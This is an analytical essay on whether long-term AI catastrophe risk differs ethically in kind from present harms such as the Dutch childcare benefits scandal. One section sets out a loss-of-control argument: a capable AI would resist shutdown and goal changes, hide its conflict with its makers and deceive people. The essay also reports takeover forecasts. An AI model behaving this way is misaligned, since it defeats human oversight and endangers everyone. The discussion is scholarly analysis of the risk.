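# Are long-term AI risks ethically different in kind from present AI harms?

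## Two sets of AI problems and the dispute between those who study them

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two broad sorts of moral problems. Present AI harm is the damage and injustice that systems already in use are causing, such as discrimination, wrongful accusation or loss of privacy. Long-term AI risk is the possibility that much more capable systems could one day cause a catastrophe. Some writers hold that the dangers of future AI differ so much from present harms that they call for different moral treatment and different priorities. Others, including the philosopher Vincent Müller, hold that nothing makes the two "significantly different".

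Each set of problems has its own research community. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the difference between the two fields as mostly one of emphasis. People in AI ethics study bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the energy that AI consumes, while people in AI safety study what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Olle Häggström is a mathematician who places himself nearer to the safety side, which may color his account of the dispute. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who spent a year at OpenAI working on safety, said in 2022 that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

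### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim part of the cost from the state. For years the tax authority wrongly labelled thousands of them as fraudsters and revoked their benefits, and a risk-scoring system helped officials select them. The affair dates to 2004 and came to light in 2018. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), ruthless demands for repayment followed, along with serious financial trouble, divorces and the removal of children from their parents' custody. In January 2021 the scandal brought down Mark Rutte's coalition government. The Irish Times' *Dutch scandal over families wrongly accused of benefit fraud deepens* reports that members of parliament spoke of "a saga of unbelievable suffering".

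Each count of the children taken into care has been higher than the last. An early figure was just over 1,100, and in May 2022 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted 1,675. *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (NL Times, 2022) reports the office's next count, which was 2,090 children from 2015 through June 2022. At the end of that period, 645 of them were still living away from their parents or guardians. The total leaves out any children removed from 2004 to 2014, because records of removals begin in 2015.

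It is unclear how many of these removals the scandal caused, since some of the 2,090 victims' children who went into care might have gone anyway. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal* (2022) cautioned that the May figures did not show whether wrongly accused parents lost their children more often than other parents did, and that the statistics office had not looked into the reasons for the removals.

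Nobody disputes that the state did wrong. In the Dutch government's announcement *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023), the minister Franc Weerwind spoke of "the injustice done" to the people affected and said that the government must take responsibility. It is less clear who the victims were. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos, that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims €30,000 or more each, despite warnings from officials.

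### Loss of control

In the other case, which is hypothetical, developers build an AI more capable than humans and lose control of it, and humanity dies out. Häggström sets out, in a short chain of premises, the argument that this could happen.

The argument for long-term AI risk starts with the premise that someone could build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and Häggström thinks it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible brain. Engineers can borrow evolution's methods and also use the human brain as a template. The argument also requires that such a machine be achievable in the not-too-distant future.

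The remaining premise is that the machine may develop goals very different from human values, and put them ahead of human welfare, unless its makers align its goals closely with those values. Häggström rests this on two theses from the work of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. The machine will do better at making paperclips if it stays switched on, gathers resources, improves itself and prevents changes to its goal. It also has a reason to hide any conflict with its makers until it is strong enough to win. It does not need robots, because it can deceive or persuade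 people into acting for it.

Häggström grants that this framework is less certain than a mathematical theorem. Müller, writing with Michael Cannon, objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that they had confused facts with values. He argued that killing seems wrong from a human point of view, and that nothing guarantees a machine would share that view.

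The loss-of-control case is an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term would still apply if some people survived but a machine held power over them permanently.

### Who thinks which problem is worse

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for current AI, has compared the two kinds of problem. In a 2023 remark that Häggström quotes, Hinton said that digital intelligence might become much smarter than humans and replace us as the "apex intelligence", and he called this possibility "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". But he added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

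Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a prominent critic of the AI industry, dismisses existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". A 2023 *Nature* editorial was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. He reports that safety researchers almost never complain to him about the actual work that AI ethicists do. Whether talk of doomsday draws attention away from present harms is an empirical question.

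These opponents do not all disagree about the same thing. Hinton assumes that both threats are real and compares how serious they are. Whittaker denies that one of them is real, and someone who came to agree with her about the facts could drop Hinton's ranking without changing any moral belief. The *Nature* title is compatible with either view, since a person can believe in a future AI doomsday and still want people to talk about present risks.

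Expected value is a common way to combine the size of a threat with its likelihood. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would kill 1,000 people and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 100 lives. Calculating expected value requires deciding whose losses count, which depends on who has moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. The Dutch parents and their children have moral status, but whether an AI system could have it is an open question.

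### Four dimensions behind two labels

Much of the literature describes the two sets of problems as "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed various writers' definitions and found that each term had several meanings at once. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by the date, as those that society is "grappling with today". It defined long-term issues by the technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is far more advanced, so a problem could meet both definitions or neither.

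Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four dimensions of AI problems. Capabilities concern whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced AI. Impacts concern whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. Certainty concerns how well people understand the problem and how speculative it still is. Extremity concerns how large the effects are.

| Dimension | Childcare benefits scandal | Loss of control |
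|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A risk-scoring system of a kind long in use | AI that surpasses humans in the abilities needed to take over |
| Impacts | Debts and lost benefits at once; some effects on families still present years later | Could begin soon after such AI exists; permanent once humanity is extinct |
| Certainty | It happened and the government admits it; the number of true victims and the cause of the removals are less clear | It has never happened; the case for it rests on argument and forecasts |
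| Extremity | Thousands of families, some of them ruined | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later |

Each dimension is a spectrum. The Dutch case is at the near end for capabilities but somewhere in the middle for impacts, because a demand for repayment has an immediate effect while a childhood in care lasts for years. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the two labels obscure this combination of current technology and lasting effects. One of the neglected questions they list is whether the injustices that present algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. They place most of their own research in the same area.

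They also divide the four into two pairs. Capabilities and impacts are about time, and each offers a possible meaning for "near-term". Certainty and extremity have more to do with why a researcher picks one problem over another. These two motives conflict, since anyone who wants to work on the largest possible effects must accept a good deal of speculation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng favored certainty when he said that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody had set foot on the planet, so nobody could work productively on the problem.

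The mixture has led people to argue past each other. Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, attacked Bostrom's case for existential risk with a survey in which experts said that superhuman AI was not coming soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed it was. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute as really being about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now. That disagreement also depends on other beliefs. Some are moral, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later, or whether the worst off come first. Others are empirical, and the one that has shifted most since 2020 is how fast AI will advance.

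### When advanced AI might arrive

Häggström proposes to abandon the word "long-term" because estimates of the time left until AI reaches its critical level of capability have shortened. As late as 2020 and 2021, these estimates tended to be in decades. The most ambitious analysis of the period, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median of about thirty years from 2020. By June 2024, when Häggström wrote, many estimates had dropped to single-digit years, and they were shorter among people closer to San Francisco. He wrote that it "invites confusion" to call an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it might happen within the decade.

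Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have since moved even earlier. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives new forecasts for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The second milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, and the forecasters put the chance of that before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

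The biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by the independent evaluator METR. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent. They then extrapolated from the new figure in several ways. Most of the resulting dates for the superhuman researcher fall in 2027, the earliest in February, while a projection based on staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

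Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The forecasters published in a hurry and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their dates also change quickly. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, automating software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions of that size within a year are a reason to treat any particular date as uncertain, including the early ones.

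Some expect danger sooner than the AI Futures Project's milestones might suggest. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's survey of reactions to METR's findings, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Because each happens at its own speed, they expect AI to take decades to transform economies and societies. They reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in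 AI's power, and regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as an incoherent idea.

Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced the thesis to the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In their view, this leaves institutions many points at which to step in. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Narayanan has since added an explicit condition. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. He takes that prospect seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". He gave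 the talk in July 2026, four months before METR published its estimate.

The two groups are partly forecasting different events. An AI could outdo every human researcher in 2027 while hospitals, courts and tax offices take until the 2040s to change how they work, and both groups would have been right about much of what they predicted. They disagree about whether AI can become dangerous before it is widely adopted. Häggström argues that it can, because a developer's use of a system for its own research might be enough if the system conceals its goals. The acceleration that METR measured comes from this kind of research use inside a company.

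On either view, dates no longer separate the two sets of problems. A child whom the Dutch authorities took into care at the age of five in 2015 turns eighteen in 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that by then AI may well surpass the best experts at nearly everything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such AI is further off or will never exist in the form its critics fear, but the capability of the system and the size of the loss would still distinguish the loss-of-control case from the childcare scandal. Häggström's own names, AI ethics and AI safety, are a poor fit for an ethical question because they seem to imply that only one side is concerned with ethics. "Long-term AI risk" remains in wide use, and it does no harm so long as readers take it as the name of a kind of problem and do not infer a date from it.

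## What "significantly different" could mean

Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli paired Häggström's essay with one by Vincent Müller in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under the heading "AI Ethics vs. AI Safety: Friends or Foes?" Häggström worries far more than Müller about existential risk from AI. But as Nyholm and colleagues point out, the two agree that concern about near-term risks should not rule out concern about long-term ones. Müller's essay is mainly about why anyone would think people have to choose between these concerns.

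### Müller's argument

Müller (2025), in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, calls the choice between short-term and long-term AI ethics a false dilemma. The steps below roughly follow the short argument in his abstract, but step 5 and the division into steps are this report's reconstruction.

1. Any rational agent considers both short-term and long-term consequences, as well as other factors.
2. People would be forced to favor one set of problems only in a very unusual situation, which Müller calls an "ethical singularity".
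3. The only serious argument that we are in such a situation has two premises: (a) the longer term involves an ethically "significantly different" situation, and (b) this demands a version of "ethical fanaticism".
4. Neither (a) nor (b) has much in its favor.
5. So we have no good reason to believe that we are in an ethical singularity.
6. We should therefore return to the "normal balance" of expected utility (another name for expected value) and work on problems in all relevant time horizons at once.

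Müller's encyclopedia entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) explains two of these terms. A technological singularity is a sharp discontinuity after which AI development escapes human control and becomes hard to predict. An ethical singularity is presumably the moral counterpart, a situation in which the usual way of weighing things up no longer works. Fanaticism is the view that a very large long-run utility overrules a medium-sized and securely foreseeable one, even if the large one is improbable. Müller does not want people to stop studying existential risk. He writes that even philosophers who reject the arguments for it should acknowledge that they might be wrong, so the discussion can be fruitful even if the probability is very low.

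Much depends on step 3, because (a) could be true without (b). The possible extinction of humanity might involve a moral principle that biased software does not, such as a ban on gambling with everyone's life. That ban might require a company to test a powerful system before switching it on, but leave budgets for present harms unchanged. A difference could also favor the present. The Dutch state owes compensation to the parents it wronged, but has no such debt to people who might one day face a rogue machine. That would be a significant ethical difference, and accepting it doesn't require fanaticism. The verdict Müller considers fanatical can also arise without (a), because an enormous loss can dominate an ordinary expected-value calculation even when its probability is tiny.

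It is also unclear how much the "normal balance" includes. In the encyclopedia entry, Müller objects to discussing AI ethics entirely in terms of risk, partly because some ethical considerations do not depend only on outcomes, and partly because some of the bad consequences are already real. If the normal balance includes rights and past wrongs as well as expected outcomes, then it already contains considerations of different kinds, which people weigh every day. Someone could then prove that long-term AI risk differs in kind from present AI harm without showing that we are in an ethical singularity.

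### Four senses of "different"

Müller's abstract does not define "significantly different", and people who call two moral problems different can mean several things. Sometimes they mean only that the subject matter is new. For example, nobody had to ask who should clear dead satellites out of orbit before Sputnik was launched in 1957. Space debris has its own experts and its own facts, but people apply old moral ideas to it about leaving a mess in a shared place.

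Sometimes "significantly different" means far more of the same good or bad. Suppose an ordinary flu season kills 500,000 people and a severe pandemic kills 50 million. The pandemic kills as many people as a hundred flu seasons, and a health ministry can use this ratio to divide its budget between the two.

A much stronger claim is that no amount of one thing can outweigh the other. Philosophers usually illustrate this by asking whether any number of mild headaches could be worse than one person's death. Let the badness of a headache be *h* and that of a death be *D*. If badness adds up, *n* headaches are worse than the death when *n* is greater than *D/h*. So even if a death is a trillion times as bad as a headache, a trillion and one headaches are worse.

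Many people find this absurd, and they can avoid it in two ways. They can compare outcomes by the number of deaths first and count headaches only to break a tie, as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match. Or they can say that each further headache adds less badness than the last. If each adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2*h*, however many people suffer. The problem with the second way is that it counts the millionth person's headache for less than the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

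Alastair Norcross, a philosopher who argued in a 1997 article that enough headaches can outweigh a death, pointed out that people accept higher speed limits for convenience even though lower ones would save lives. Another argument proceeds by small steps. One death seems less bad than some large number of people losing their legs, which seems less bad than some much larger number of people losing a foot, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who thinks that headaches can never outweigh a death has to find a step where no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one, or else deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. The comparison is even harder when the death is only a possibility. If a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone outweighs any number of headaches, nobody may drive to a pharmacy to get aspirin for a stadium full of people with headaches.

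Two cases can also differ because different principles or decision rules apply to them. In English and American law, the claimant in most civil suits wins if the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that a man took a car, a civil court can order him to pay for it and a criminal court can acquit him of stealing it. The usual explanation is that the state commits a special kind of wrong when it punishes an innocent person. The size of the loss does not explain the difference, because civil damages can run to millions and the penalty for a theft can be small.

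Each of these senses gives a different claim about long-term AI risk.

| Sense of "different" | Claim about long-term AI risk | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|
| New subject matter | Ethics has never had to deal with machines that could take control from humans | Neither, taken alone |
| Larger quantity | Extinction is billions of times worse than a wrongful accusation of fraud | Degree |
| A value that no amount of the other can outweigh | No number of wrongful accusations could be as bad as the end of humanity | Kind |
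| Another principle or decision rule | Ordinary weighing is fine for biased software, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity | Kind |

Müller presumably accepts that superintelligent machines would be a new topic and that extinction would be a greater loss than a wrongful accusation. Expected utility can already handle new topics and large quantities, so neither difference would force anyone to choose. On the most charitable reading of his argument, premise (a) asserts a difference in kind, and he finds little reason to believe there is one.

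### The dispute over computer ethics

In the 1990s and early 2000s, philosophers had a similar argument about whether the moral problems of computing were unique. Maner (1996) held that computer ethics contains issues that would not have existed without computers. His test was to look for a satisfactory analogy that didn't involve computers, and he took the failure to find one as evidence that the issue was unique.

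In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner also made the more modest claim that computing permanently transforms some old issues so much that they need independent study. One of his examples is property, where the question "What do I own?" becomes "What exactly is it that I own when I own something?" A bicycle's owner can answer easily, but the buyer of a program has a copy that anyone can duplicate without taking it away, and might own the disk, the right to run the code or something else.

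In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (2001), Johnson asked what it is about computers, "as opposed to bicycles or toasters or light bulbs", that creates uncertainty about right and wrong, and whether the issues require a "new ethics" or are old issues in a new guise. She took a middle position, arguing that they are new species of familiar moral problems.

Herman Tavani, another philosopher of computing, pointed out in 2002 that the case for uniqueness often rested on a fallacy, which was to conclude that because computers have unique features and raise ethical issues, some of those issues must be unique. Motor vehicles made hit-and-run accidents possible, but people already knew that it was wrong to injure someone carelessly and leave the victim in the road. Computing may still raise unique ethical issues, but anyone who believes it does has to identify something new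 in the ethics as well as in the technology.

*Foundational issues in information ethics* describes the most demanding form of ethical difference, in which some acts involving computers have ethical qualities that no other acts have. Existing concepts such as obligatory, permissible and good are supposed to cover every act, so an act of this sort would need a concept that nobody has yet. Long-term AI risk does not seem to be different in this way, because if building a machine that may destroy humanity is wrong, it is wrong in the usual sense.

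The same fallacy is easy to commit with AI. A machine that surpasses humans at everything would be unlike any earlier technology, and it would raise ethical issues, but it would not follow that those issues differ in kind from older ones. They might not even be new by Maner's test, because rebellious servants and conquest by better-armed invaders have provided analogies for centuries. The topic is also older than the field that studies it. Müller's encyclopedia entry traces the fear of machines taking over to Samuel Butler in 1863, and Nyholm and colleagues note that Alan Turing discussed losing control over thinking machines in 1951. If novelty of subject matter were what counted, deepfakes would have a stronger claim to being different than loss of control would.

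Present AI harms face the same scrutiny. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, observe that ventilators run on electricity, yet studying "electricity ethics" would teach nobody much about when to switch off life support. They apply this to software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. If predictive policing itself is wrong, it would be just as wrong to pick out the offenders with a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be a case of this. If officials had chosen whom to investigate from a handwritten list of suspicious surnames, and then demanded the same repayments just as ruthlessly, most of the wrong would have remained. Frank and Klincewicz conclude that anyone who treats something as a special concern of AI ethics should first argue that it is one, since time spent on AI takes time away from other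 problems.

### Which AI problems are ethically new

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have done much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligent AI, argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that only some AI problems call for a new ethics. They write that designing a robot arm that avoids crushing people is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa. The arm poses new programming challenges, "but no new ethical challenges".

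They also imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns down black applicants, although race is not among its inputs. The algorithm may be using addresses in poor neighborhoods. When an algorithm takes over work that humans used to do, they argue, it inherits the social requirements of that work. A loan officer should be able to explain a refusal, treat similar applicants alike and take the blame for a mistake, and a bank that replaces the officer with software still has to meet these requirements. On this account, a typical present AI harm occurs when software fails to meet standards that already applied to the people who did the work.

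They do use the phrase "qualitatively different" about artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can work across many domains as a human can. The makers of a toaster can picture everything likely to happen inside it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its individual moves, because a program limited to moves they had thought of would have played no better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves would tend toward a win. A general AI would act in situations that its designers had not imagined, so they could not check its behavior case by case and would have to verify what it was trying to do.

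This difference is large, but it is mostly one of engineering. The makers of the sofa, the robot arm and the general AI all have a duty not to hurt people, though it is harder for some of them to know whether they have fulfilled it. The difference also no longer separates present AI from future AI. When the paper was written, a program that played chess could not play checkers. Language models now write, program and give advice in situations their makers did not foresee, and Nyholm and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 claim that one of its models could work autonomously for a whole workday.

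Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the most clearly new ethical problems come from artificial minds that might have moral status. One of their examples is an "upload", a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. Suppose a conscious upload thinks a thousand times faster than a human and receives a four-year prison sentence. It will experience 4,000 years in prison if the court counts calendar time, but it will be released in about a day and a half if the court counts the time it experiences. Courts have never had to decide which kind of time matters, because the two are practically the same for humans.

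Reproduction is another example. Many societies believe that people may decide how many children to have, and that society must provide for children whose parents cannot. Humans can live with both norms because raising a child takes many years. A digital mind could copy itself in the time it takes to copy a file. At one doubling an hour, a single digital mind would become almost 17 million within a day. All of them would need electricity and computer time, so society could not keep both norms for long.

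Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that people should not mistake "mid-level" principles for foundational ones. Reproductive freedom is a mid-level principle that works well under certain empirical conditions, such as human pregnancy taking nine months. When those conditions change, the principle may have to change too, even if the deeper reasons for it stay the same.

If a difference in kind requires "another principle", and only a new foundation counts as one, then a strict utilitarian can never find a difference in kind between any two things, because they think every rule ultimately serves to maximize well-being. Even murder and illegal parking would differ only in degree. It is more useful to count new mid-level principles as well, and to ask in each case whether the principle follows from old values and new facts. Even if it does, it can still change what governments and companies ought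 to do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the ethical challenges of superintelligence "quite literally unprecedented" because the stakes rise from the individual scale to a global or cosmic one. Their examples at the individual scale are an unjust mortgage refusal, a house fire and the mistreatment of an artificial person. At the larger scale, humanity dies out and nothing worthwhile replaces it. This is a difference in quantity unless one also argues that human extinction is bad in a way that no number of smaller disasters could match.

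### Hans Jonas on the reach of technology

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology did require a new principle. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that earlier ethics assumed that human actions only had effects nearby and in the near future. People could keep promises and treat neighbors fairly without considering the distant future, because nothing they did could seriously damage nature or humanity as a whole. He believed technology had changed this, because its effects now spread around the planet, accumulate over generations and may be irreversible.

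Jonas argued that the old principles could not simply be extended to the new situation. Immanuel Kant had asked whether everyone could act on a given rule without contradiction. But the idea of humanity coming to an end contains no contradiction, so Kant's test does not forbid the living to secure their own happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative to act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth. He added that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, and that when so much is at stake, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success.

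Part of Jonas's proposal seems to apply old ethics to new facts. He exaggerated how narrow his predecessors had been. A century earlier, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already written that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness. Anyone who accepts that, and then learns that burning coal will harm people in 300 years, has a reason to burn less coal without needing a new imperative. Other parts of the proposal are harder to reduce to old ethics. A duty to ensure that there are future people at all is not a duty to avoid harming anyone, since people who never exist suffer no harm. And someone who refuses every bet on humanity's survival is not maximizing expected value, because that would mean taking the bet if the odds and the prize were good enough. Both are candidates for a difference in kind, since the duty rests on another principle and the refusal follows another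 decision rule.

Even if Jonas was right about both, they would not neatly separate long-term AI risk from present AI harm. He was writing about the technology of his own time, including environmental damage and the prospect of genetic engineering, and he drew his line between modern technology and everything before it. Some present AI harms fall on the modern side. Nyholm and colleagues count AI's enormous energy consumption among its current ethical issues, and carbon dioxide from a power plant that serves a data center today will keep warming the planet for centuries. A wrongly revoked childcare benefit falls on the other side. Jonas's prohibition on betting with humanity's existence comes closer to separating present from long-term problems, though it would apply equally to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

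### Three questions for any proposed difference

The disputes over computing and over Jonas's new ethics went wrong, or repeated themselves, at three points. Each point suggests a question to ask about any feature that supposedly sets long-term AI risks apart from present harms.

1. Is it a difference in kind or only in amount?
2. Does it follow the line between present and long-term problems?
3. Would it change what we ought to do?

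One way to test whether two harms differ in kind or only in amount is to keep adding more of the smaller one. If some number of childcare scandals, however large, would be as bad as the catastrophe, then the difference in badness is one of amount. The two could still differ in kind in another way, if some principle or rule applies to one and not to the other. Even a difference in amount can justify a different response, as when a fire brigade sends more engines to a burning factory than to a burning shed.

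A feature of AI can be important without separating long-term risks from present harms. In the volume that contains Müller's essay, Paula Boddington and Thomas Grote debate what is distinctive about AI ethics. As Nyholm and colleagues summarize them, Boddington thinks older fields of practical ethics offer useful resources for AI and help show where it poses particularly difficult questions, while Grote doubts that bioethics can offer much guidance on method, because ethical issues in AI have a different structure. If Grote is right, AI differs from medicine, but this applies to a hospital's diagnostic software as much as to a future superintelligence. A feature also fails to separate the two categories if it belongs to some present harms and some future ones. It may justify special treatment for every problem that has it, but calling a problem "long-term" adds nothing to that justification.

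A difference between two cases changes what we ought to do only if it is morally relevant, meaning that it can justify treating them differently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the material a being runs on is not morally relevant. If two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on brain cells. They compare the material to skin color, which makes it easy to tell two people apart but gives no reason to treat one of them worse.

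A morally relevant difference might change the rule people apply to a problem or the share of money and attention they give it, and either can change without the other. For example, a parliament can require stronger proof in criminal trials than in civil ones without deciding how many judges to assign to each kind.

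## Scale and whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

The best-known argument that human extinction is uniquely bad comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

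Killing 99% of people causes 99 times as many deaths as killing the remaining 1%, so Parfit is wrong if only deaths count. But he also counted everyone who would have lived later. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, civilization so far would have lasted a fraction of a second.

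Nick Bostrom estimated the loss in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, each for about a century, there would be 10^16 lives over a billion years. By this estimate, the second step is more than a million times as large as the first, provided that the survivors of the first war rebuild.

Parfit's ranking can be right even if the future is much shorter than that. A steady population of a billion people who each live for a century adds 10 million new lives a year, so the second step becomes the larger one if humanity would otherwise have lasted about 800 more years. Bostrom's less conservative estimates are far higher than 10^16. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that our descendants might someday settle a large part of the accessible universe, and the far future is so large in these arguments because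 of the number of individuals who could live there.

All of these figures assume that lives that have not yet begun count morally, which many philosophers deny, and that those lives would be good. Crisp (2021) argued in *Would extinction be so bad?* that the amount of suffering on Earth makes the value of the planet's continued existence an open question. If the average future life would be bad for the person living it, the prospect of 10^16 such lives would be a reason to welcome extinction.

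### Amount or kind

People understandably think extinction is a different kind of catastrophe, because it takes away the entire future as well as the lives of those who die. The badness of a war would therefore jump with the last few deaths instead of rising smoothly with the number of dead.

But ordinary quantities can behave like this too. Suppose a farmer has 100 sacks of seed corn. If mice eat 99, he has some terrible years while he rebuilds his stock from the last sack, but if they eat all 100, there will never be another harvest. The last sack contains the same corn as the others and is worth far more to him only because of the harvests that would have come from it.

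Adding more of the smaller harm gives the same result. If humanity recovered to 8 billion after each war, about 1.26 million wars that each killed 99 percent of people would kill 10^16 people in total. That number of wars is absurdly large but finite. Classical utilitarians are one of the two groups Parfit expected to agree with him. They can agree with Sidgwick that destroying humanity would be by far the greatest conceivable crime, but they measure it on the same scale as every other crime.

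Someone could insist that no number of such wars would be as bad as extinction. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit examined a claim with the same structure, the Lexical View, which holds that no number of mediocre lives could have as much value as one blissful life. He thought that such views were coherent, and that they were more plausible when the two things compared belong to quite different categories, as in Cardinal Newman's belief that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin. The claim about extinction is therefore hard to defend if the loss consists of human lives, because the wars destroy human lives too.

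### What the public thinks

Parfit was guessing when he wrote about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 percent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

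Different participants saw different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, which the researchers picked because their extinction would have little effect on humans. In another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that humanity, unless it died out, would live on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

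| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia for those who come later | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

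The percentages are shares of those who gave the expected ranking. Parfit's guess was right, as about four in five members of the public thought the first difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this explanation, although a reminder that mentions only one consideration also hints at the expected answer. The sterility result is weaker, since in the American sample the difference from the basic version narrowly missed statistical significance. The utopia version added both a wonderful future and a statement that extinction would mean the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", so some participants may have been thinking of culture and not of happy lives.

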